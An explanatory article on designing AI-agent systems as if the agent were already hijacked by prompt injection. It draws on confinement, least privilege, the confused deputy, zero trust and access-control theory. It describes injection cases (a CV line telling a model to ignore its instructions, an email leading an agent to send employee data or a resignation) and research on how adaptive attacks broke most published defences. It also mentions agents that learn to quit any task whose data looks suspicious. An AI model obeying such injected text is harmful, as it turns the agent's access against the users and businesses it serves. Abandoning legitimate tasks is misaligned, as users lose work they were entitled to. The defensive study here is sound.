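# Limiting the harm a hijacked AI agent can do: assume-compromise arguments under prompt injection

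## What does it mean to assume that an AI agent is compromised?

Assuming that an AI agent is compromised means designing everything around it as though an attacker already chose its actions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that other software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. Agents read text that strangers can write, and a stranger who words that text well may take control of the agent. Some security engineers and safety researchers therefore plan for a takeover and try to show that the limits on what the agent is allowed and able to do would keep the harm below a stated level.

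### Agents and injected instructions

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool and fills in the details of the call, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back as text for the model to read before it picks the next call. For example, a user might ask for a summary of last week's email about an event, saved to a file. The agent would search the mail, open messages and write the file without the user choosing any of those steps.

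Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security engineers call it indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter's software puts the CV and the recruiter's instructions into a single prompt, and the model has no built-in boundary between the two. The candidate gets the interview without needing access to the recruiter's computer.

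The trick does little harm because the model can only produce a score. If the recruiter had also given it a mailbox and the other applicants' files, the same trick could have done much more harm.

The recruiter's engineers also can't simply forbid the model to act on anything it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to take instructions from what they find. For example, a tool's documentation tells the agent how to use the tool, and a bug report may send it to another that it also has to read. They argue that a helpful change of course differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where instructions come from.

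### A shop's support agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. An online shop uses an agent to answer support tickets, which anyone can send. The agent can look up 10,000 customer records, issue refunds of up to £50 each and £1,000 a day in total, and send email to any address. The shop has a sensible reason for granting each permission. On a normal morning, the agent reads a complaint about a broken kettle, finds the order, refunds £30 and writes to the customer.

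Now a ticket arrives with injected text in it, and the agent starts following the attacker's instructions. An agent in this state is called hijacked or compromised. Its *blast radius* is everything it could now read, change, send or spend, directly or through other systems. This includes the customer records, the day's refunds and a mailbox that writes in the shop's name. A convincing message from the shop's own address might persuade a supplier to change a delivery, which the agent has no permission to do itself. Engineers call what an agent may do directly its *permission*. The blast radius depends on the agent's *authority*, which also covers what it can bring about through other programs and people.

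A *harm bound* is a stated upper limit on the harm a hijacked agent can do. One example is "At most £1,000 a day leaves the shop in refunds", though a full bound would also have to cover the records and the email. Whether the refund limit holds depends on what enforces it. If the shop only writes the limit into the agent's instructions, an attacker who has taken over the model can make it ignore them. A defence made only of prompts, as lecture slides from UT Austin put it, "asks the attacked component to police itself". If the payment service keeps its own count and refuses any refund that would pass £1,000, the limit holds whatever the agent has read.

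A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An *assume-compromise argument* is an argument of this kind that the harm stays acceptable even if the agent is fully hijacked. The shop's safety case could include the claim that the refund cap holds. The evidence might be a test in which engineers bypass the model, send refund requests straight to the payment service and see at what point it refuses them.

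### From confinement to "assume breach"

The problem of running useful software that nobody can vouch for is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, but it might also pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program, so the customer's protection could not depend on the program being honest.

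Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation: the confined program calls no other program. He also called this rule quite impractical. Real programs call the supervisor, the part of the system that manages files and divides up the machine's time, and the customer has to trust it. Any untrusted program that the confined one calls must also be confined. Data could still leak through routes not meant for communication. A program might vary how heavily it loads the machine while an accomplice program reads the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called such routes *covert channels*. Closing them completely could take considerable resources, so for a customer who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much the channels could carry. An assume-compromise argument similarly sets a limit on harm that is above zero and follows from how the system is built.

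Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws" and offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The most relevant here is *least privilege*, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Because such a limit depends only on what an agent can access, it applies to the agent's honest mistakes as much as to an attack. In their example of controlled access, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the list of everyone who holds a reservation. By that standard, the shop's agent has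 far too much access, because it needs only one customer's record to answer a ticket but can open 10,000.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why a blast radius is hard to determine from a list of permissions. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access file X, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who is allowed to make that change, and so on.

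A program can also do harm with privileges it has good reason to hold. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned customers' source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

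The compiler's code had been correct when the programmers wrote it, and no one had broken into it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. A program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them has since been called a *confused deputy*. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer without a token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

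The shop's agent is also a confused deputy, because it has the right to see customer records and whoever sent the malicious ticket does not. David C thinks the agent is a worse case than the compiler because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks less likely or less damaging.

Corporate network security went through a similar change. The older design put strong defences at the edge of the network and trusted whatever was inside, so an attacker who got past the edge could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the alternative, *zero trust*, a way of designing access that assumes an attacker is already present. Users and devices are not trusted just because they are inside the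 network. Each request for a resource has to pass a check, which grants the least access the task needs. The 2020 paper compares the older design to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust keeps the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to the resources they protect.

This attitude is usually called "assume breach". The US National Security Agency lists it as a guiding principle in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), which describes a scenario where an intruder has taken over an employee's computer. On an ordinary network, the intruder reaches "vast stores of data". On a zero-trust network, the machine's permissions and the divisions between parts of the network restrict the intruder, so "a level of compromise occurs" but the damage is limited. The scenario is an illustration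 and includes no measurement of how much damage a real network avoided. Engineers have since applied the same reasoning to agents. *Inside the Lethal Trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, argues that defenders once gave up on stopping every piece of malware from running and turned to containing it, and that they should likewise now "assume breach of the LLM" (the large language model inside the agent).

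### A different question

Assuming that an AI agent is compromised means asking what can happen if it is fooled, rather than whether it will be. According to *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, an injection's success depends both on how the agent interprets the content and on the controls that its environment enforces. An assume-compromise argument assumes the worst about the agent's interpretation and relies entirely on the controls. David C makes that worst case concrete, writing that the impact of an injection is whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

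This makes the shop's problem easier to think about. What a fooled agent could do depends mainly on the access the shop has granted, which the shop controls and can look up today. How often the agent will be fooled depends on the attacker's skill and the model the shop runs, and may change with the next model. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, leaves the continuing work against prompt injection to model developers. It points businesses that deploy agents towards sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs), least-privilege access and monitoring.

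Designers can assume that an agent is compromised without predicting that it will be hijacked, and they can still try to make it harder to hijack. David C recommends marking outside content so that the model is less likely to obey it, and also constraining the system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

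### What the assumption covers, and what it still trusts

The assumption covers the model and everything it decides, including which tool to call and what to put in the call. It also covers things that are easier to forget, such as the agent's judgement that a ticket looks suspicious or its own account of what it did. Once the agent is hijacked, evidence of its actions has to come from logs that other systems keep, such as the payment service's, rather than from the log it writes about itself.

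A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work properly for its security guarantees to hold. In older systems, it consists of hardware and software that behave predictably. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many agent systems it also includes the model. They point out that if a security check gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 per cent. Assuming compromise removes the model from the trusted base. Other components remain in it, and anyone arguing from this assumption needs to identify them.

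*Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor that sits between an agent and the outside world, lists unusually explicitly what an attacker can and cannot control. The attacker controls every input that the operator has not declared trusted. The attacker cannot reach the user and the task, the operator and the operator's policy, the host machine and the layer that isolates the agent, or the monitor itself. For the shop, this means trusting the operating system, the payment service's count and the database's access rules. If a manager has to approve unusual refunds, the shop trusts the manager too.

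The policy is perhaps the most delicate item on that list. The developer of a phone app fixes its permissions in advance, and an analyst can compare them with what the code does. An agent has no fixed code to compare. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A person or program has to work out what they are, and by then the agent may already have read an attacker's text. If that text can influence the new permissions, the attacker can help set the policy that was supposed to contain him.

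A policy can also be wrong from the start. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes software that blocks an agent's clicks on any page element containing a word such as "refund" or "delete" unless the user confirms, and claims that this prevents irreversible actions even when the model is compromised. The check rightly sits outside the model, but it relies on a list of forbidden words, so a button that does the same thing under another label would get through. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised the opposite default, denying access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in a rule that grants access quickly shows up as a refusal, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access may go unnoticed.

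People also make mistakes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for agent developers, gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Anyone who counts on the shop's manager to catch bad refunds has to assume that the manager reads them.

The argument in *Kairos* does not cover an agent that breaks through the isolation layer, attacks that only make the service unavailable, or covert channels, which Lampson discussed in 1973. It also excludes harm that the agent does solely through the text of its reply. That is a large exception for a support agent, because a hijacked one could tell a customer to send his card number to a stranger, and no limit on refunds or records would prevent it.

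## Why not rely on the model to resist injected instructions?

Planning for a hijacked agent is necessary because no developer can guarantee that a trained model will ignore every injected instruction. Developers have made a lot of progress, and the best models of 2026 resist most of the injections that testers send them. But several defences that looked almost perfect in their designers' tests failed once attackers had time to work on them.

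### Why the flaw may be permanent

Security engineers have already solved a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data to store or look up, even if it contains SQL.

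David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a cure. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so it has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give instructions priority, or scan the text for attacks, but in his view these all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, gave the same explanation at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

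This reasoning explains why nobody can promise that a model will resist every injection. But a model with no built-in boundary might still learn to respect one almost all the time, so experiments are needed to find out how often injections succeed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough experiment so far is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve recent defences. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

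| How the defence works | Success rate of the team's automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds markings, reminders or instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100% |
| Puts a separate detector beside the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
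| Checks the input using something the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2 per cent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks with injections planted in them. Nasr and colleagues used the same tasks with a different attack.

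Their attacks used a program that repeatedly tested injected texts on the defended model, kept the ones that came closest to working and revised them. In one variant, a second language model wrote the texts and used their scores to improve later ones. In another, the program generated new texts from the most successful earlier ones. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score.

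The loop found weaknesses specific to each defence. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. One successful attack presented the malicious step as something the task required, so repeating the task didn't stop it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. An attacker who knew this could write an injection that stayed inactive during the second run.

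The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded against all of them.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show whether it would stop an attacker who adapts. The attacks in the set worked against some earlier model, and the defence's designers can adjust their system until those attacks fail, but a real attacker will then write new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust, and that the best evidence it can provide is a serious attempt to break the defence that fails.

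*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study that suggests why training on known attacks generalises so poorly. Researchers hardened a small model twice, once with each of two automated attack tools. One tool had collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against attacks that neither version had seen. In its worst result, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think the tools had found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked ones they knew to be vulnerable, but the pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. Their improved training method cut the success rate of ready-made attacks to below half a per cent, but attackers who kept rewriting their attacks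 for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

The high rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* describe what an attacker achieves after a long search with plenty of computing power, so 95 per cent is not the chance that a first malicious email works. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the tests differed.

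### An injection that looks like office work

A prompt injection can be subtler than a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, which a filter could catch. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack is an email that reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary chores, such as finalising job descriptions, it asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system". It adds that the reader's assistant already has authority to send them.

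In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, and the figure applies to one email and one request. The example is important because the email contains so little for a filter to detect. OpenAI compares the filter's job to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. If someone writes in a ticket to the online shop that a manager has already approved a refund, the wording doesn't show whether that's true.

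OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to look for injections that work against the agent built into its Atlas browser. One was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and called deterministic guarantees "challenging".

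### What current models achieve

The newest figures come mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. For Anthropic's Claude models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model. Several of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to hijack agents.

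| Model | Test | Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injections | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 1; 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% |
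| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test with "very strong" attacks | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

Within each test, the newer model is clearly harder to hijack, but comparisons between tests are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 per cent within 15 attempts in OpenAI's card and 20.0 per cent in the figures that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic's card. The gap between Opus 5 at 2.0 per cent and Astra at 8.5 per cent may therefore partly reflect different sets of attacks.

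Both Astra results might also understate how well an attacker who targeted Astra specifically would do, which is the kind of weakness *The Attacker Moves Second* describes. OpenAI used its automated attacker to train the model as well as to test it. The 1,810 contest attacks date from the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so their writers were probably working against other models.

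Results vary just as much with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. A stronger attacker seems a more plausible explanation for this increase than a newer model that is much easier to fool. If so, the 0 per cent for Opus 4.6 was partly due to a weaker attack.

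The shop therefore can't look up its own rate in a system card. Its agent reads tickets and issues refunds, but the closest published test may involve code or web pages.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

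1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. It passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt. At 0.2 per cent, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the chance is about 18 per cent for 100 attempts and 86 per cent for 1,000, and sending 1,000 support tickets costs very little.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the Opus 4.5 results show how much that matters. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63. (That the second figure matches the one in the previous paragraph is a coincidence.)

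One likely reason is that a reported rate is an average over many scenarios, some much easier to attack than others. In a hypothetical extreme case, an attack always works in five scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 95. Its success rate is 5 per cent after one attempt and still 5 per cent after 100, where the formula would predict over 99 per cent. Any mixture of easy and hard scenarios makes the actual rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts. Attempts are also not fully independent when an attacker keeps sending the same text to the same model.

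Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can use each failure to improve the next attempt, as they did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They can also practise before they attack the real target. OpenAI's attacking model tries its injections in a simulator before choosing one, and an outsider with access to a similar agent could do much the same. The shop might then see only one malicious ticket, after hundreds of failed attempts elsewhere.

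The defender can learn as well. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the shop blocks a sender after three suspicious tickets, the attacker may never make the 100 attempts the formula assumes. Because some effects raise the risk and others lower it, the formula is best used to show that a small rate per attempt can become a large one over a year, not to predict how large.

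### The case for trusting the model more

Still, the model's resistance is useful. In OpenAI's own tests, a single indirect injection succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. OpenAI says most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak a conversation fail because its training leads it to refuse.

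Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it can't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent random samples of what the agent will meet, a true rate as high as 2.3 per cent would still produce no failures one time in 20. The scenarios aren't random samples, and attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.

A lower success rate does reduce the expected harm, whether or not the attempts are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop receives 100 malicious tickets a year and each successful attack costs it £1,000. At a success rate of 1 per cent per ticket, its expected loss is £1,000 a year. At 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is £200, a saving the operator has good reason to consider when choosing a model.

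The critics' claim is also easy to overstate. They argue that nobody can guarantee an agent will resist, not that it will be hijacked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the published percentages come from attacks in test environments and aren't the probability of a breach in real use. Many agents may never meet a determined attacker, and Nasr and colleagues accept that even an imperfect detector is useful against careless ones.

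Lowering the rate of successful attacks further may make a model less useful. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which draws on 279,000 attacks from a public game in which players try to get past a model's defences, reports that defences such as protective instructions can have this effect even when they block nothing. Zorz describes agents that learn to quit whenever the data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. But the loss isn't inevitable. After the researchers' improved training, one small model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86 per cent.

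### Why assume certainty when the rate is low?

The expected harm from an injection attempt is the probability of a hijack multiplied by the average harm if one happens. Better models reduce the probability. In an assume-compromise argument, we set the probability to one and try to limit the harm.

The assume-compromise argument doesn't depend on the probability that an injection succeeds, which is hard to measure for a particular agent and can change suddenly when somebody finds a new attack. Engineers can also test a limit by starting with an agent they have hijacked on purpose, without first finding a successful injection.

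The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on how much harm the agent can do, because attackers choose their targets. An agent that can move £1 million will attract more skilled and persistent attackers than one that can refund £30. A success rate measured while the agent could do little may therefore understate the risk once its owner gives it more access. This is a good reason not to loosen a limit just because the latest model scored well.

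A company that assumes a hijack is certain treats a model that fails once in ten attempts the same as one that fails once in 10,000. It therefore ignores the benefit of better training and may withhold access that would have been worth the risk. For refunds, it makes sense for the shop to use both the cap and the attack's success rate. The cap fixes the most it can lose in a day, and the success rate helps it estimate how often it will lose that much. With the customer records, one successful attack could expose all 10,000, and a small expected loss would not help the shop in the year that happened. The shop therefore has much more reason to plan for the records as if the hijack were certain.

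OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will try to deceive. Companies train these workers to recognise common tricks, but their refund systems still limit how much a worker can give away.

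## How is a limit on the harm stated and argued?

A limit on harm takes the form "if this agent is fully hijacked, the harm stays below L", where L is an amount the operator states in advance. To work out L, engineers can start from David C's rule that the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

For the online shop, this means imagining that a stranger, instead of the model, has the agent's access to customer records, refunds and email. The engineers should also count any information the agent already holds, such as the text of earlier tickets or a password left in a settings file, because the stranger would have it without calling any tool.

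The rule describes a situation for the shop to imagine, but the shop needs a number. That number depends partly on details the rule doesn't specify, such as how long the stranger has before somebody notices him.

### Six premises

In a safety case, the claim about L would rest on six smaller claims.

| Premise | What it means for the shop | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The list of effects the agent can reach is complete | The list covers records, refunds, email and whatever these can set off elsewhere | The total leaves out a harm |
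| Something outside the model enforces each restriction | The payment service refuses any refund that would pass £1,000 | The attacker ignores the restriction |
| Each effect has a worst-case cost | The shop can put a figure on a bad refund, an exposed record and a false email | Part of the total has no upper limit |
| The hijack ends within a known time | Staff switch the agent off within three days | The attacker gets a new refund allowance every day |
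| Nothing harmful survives the reset | The attacker has left no note for the agent to read next week | The hijack starts again |
| No other agent falls to the same attack | The shop's purchasing agent hasn't read the same ticket | The shop suffers several losses at once |

With these premises, the worst case becomes a sum. Suppose that effect *i* costs at most *cᵢ* each time it happens, that it can happen at most *rᵢ* times a day and *Nᵢ* times altogether, and that the hijack lasts at most *T* days. Then

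harm ≤ Σ *cᵢ* × min(*rᵢT*, *Nᵢ*).

For each effect, the shop takes the smaller of two numbers: the amount the daily limit allows over the whole hijack and the total amount there is to take. It multiplies that number by the effect's maximum cost, then adds up the results for all effects. If any effect has neither kind of limit, or has no maximum cost, the sum has no upper limit.

Adding up the costs is correct only if the effects don't make each other worse. An attacker with both the customer records and the shop's mailbox could email each customer about a real order, which would fool far more people than a generic message. The shop therefore has to estimate the cost of an exposed record assuming the attacker can also send email. Some security engineers go further and forbid certain combinations of access.

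Engineers can test most of the premises, such as the refund cap, fairly directly. They can also hijack the agent on purpose and time how long the staff take to notice, but this drill gives a typical time, and *T* must be a maximum. The shop would do better to shut the agent down and rebuild it every three days, whether or not anyone suspects a hijack. Then *T* depends on a timer instead of the staff's alertness, provided that nothing harmful survives the rebuild.

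The premise that fails most easily is that the list is complete. An engineer can test each effect on the list, but no test can show that nothing is missing. The sum also gives no sign of a missing effect, because it still looks reasonable.

### Permission and authority

One reason effects are left out is that an agent can cause things it has no permission to do itself. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on how programs can cooperate without fully trusting each other, explains this with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to the system's password file. Bob doesn't, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the *authority* to write to the file, although the list of permissions shows no connection between him and the file. His authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior.

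In the shop's case, the hijacked agent is Bob, and the supplier who might redirect a delivery is Alice. Whether the agent has authority over deliveries depends on whether the supplier acts on the shop's emails without checking them. The shop can't find that out from its own settings.

Miller compares several ways of estimating what Bob could do. Looking up his current permissions is trivial, but relying on them is unsafe because they leave out indirect access. Working out exactly what he will be able to do is intractable, since it depends on the behaviour of every program and person he can influence. A third way is to assume that everybody he can reach, directly or through others, will do anything they are able to. This is easy and never misses an overt route, but it rejects many designs that would have been fine. If an agent can email anyone, this method implies that the shop has authority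 over everything that anyone with an email address can do, which is too broad to be useful.

Miller's preferred estimate narrows this down by using what is known about how some intermediaries behave. If the supplier has agreed to confirm every change of address by phone, the shop can take deliveries off the list. The shop then has to trust the supplier to make the calls, so the argument depends on the supplier as well as the payment service and the database. Any intermediary whose behaviour the shop can't vouch for has to stay in the worst case.

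Miller points out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. An agent whose only permission is to send email from the finance director's address still has a great deal of authority. Miller defined both terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, proposed formal definitions for a small model programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

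### Could a program check the list?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can, for every possible system, read the access rules and list everything an agent might eventually get access to. Such a list would help in arguing for a limit on the harm.

They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and a set of rights in each cell. Simple commands change the table. One might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it, and another might create a new file. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of changes, with no loops. The *safety question* is whether some sequence of commands could ever put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

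Harrison and his co-authors proved that this question has no general answer by showing how to make such a table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the table, a chain of users represents the tape, and the rights each user holds over himself represent the symbol at that point. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands add a certain right to the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system would be able to tell this, so no such algorithm can exist.

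This works only if the table can keep growing. Real computers have limited storage, and if nobody can create new users or files, a program could in principle try every possible table. But Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is still hard enough in general that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stressed that their result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding an algorithm that decides safety for a whole class of systems. They found one for systems in which each command makes only a single change, though they called such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about how hard this restricted case is. According to Miller, people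 often take the paper to mean that safety is never decidable, when it shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable.

The safety question also needs care, because the owner of a file can always give away access to it, so by the strict definition almost every system leaks. Harrison and his co-authors therefore suggested removing trusted users from the table before asking the question, though in an assume-compromise argument the agent always stays in the table.

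### A model where the answer is easy

Other researchers looked for rules simple enough to analyse. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, noted that many supposedly secure systems had been broken within hours. They blamed informal arguments, which overlook the complicated ways simple protection rules can interact. Lipton and Snyder (1977) then published *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. In both titles, "linear time" means that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

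Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the model behind these algorithms. It represents a system as a diagram in which arrows show who has which rights over what. Only four things can change the diagram:

- *Take*: a user with the "take" right over something can copy any right it has.
- *Grant*: a user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the user has.
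- *Create*: a user can make something new and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: a user can give up rights.

If everything in the diagram is a user who can act, one user can get a right held by another exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them. A program can check this by following the arrows.

The direction of the arrows doesn't affect whether a right can be passed. Suppose Ann can grant rights to Carl but can't take any from him, and she wants a right that he has. She creates a new folder and grants Carl the right to put things into it. Carl puts his right into the folder, and Ann takes it out. An engineer who saw only that rights could flow from Ann to Carl would miss that they can also flow from Carl to Ann.

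Carl had to cooperate, and the basic test assumes that everyone does. That assumption is correct for a hijacked agent but harsh for the shop's manager. Snyder therefore also analysed theft, in which the owners of a right never hand it over but may still help the thief in other ways, because they "could be duped into participating". He also gave a method for finding the smallest number of users who must act before a right can be transferred. The shop could find the same number for each harm on its list. A refund needs only the agent, while a stolen delivery also needs a supplier who believes the email.

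The shop's real software won't follow these four rules exactly, and a diagram of rights doesn't show every movement of information. If the agent copies a customer's address into an email, the recipient learns the address without anybody's rights changing. The shop can, however, keep its own system simple enough to analyse. If neither the agent nor anyone it can influence can create accounts or change permissions, today's permissions will still apply next week. The engineers still have to ask what the agent could cause through other people and programs, but they no longer have to work out how its permissions might grow.

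### When the list names the wrong things

A list of an agent's effects can also be wrong about what the agent does directly. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) examines attacks on coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. In many of them, a safety check approved a name, such as a file name, and the action then affected something else. For example, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like a file in the user's project but was really a link to a file in the user's home folder. The approval message showed only the link's name. Someone listing these assistants' effects would have wrongly written "edits project files". In other cases, the agent left a file in the project that another program later ran outside the agent's sandbox.

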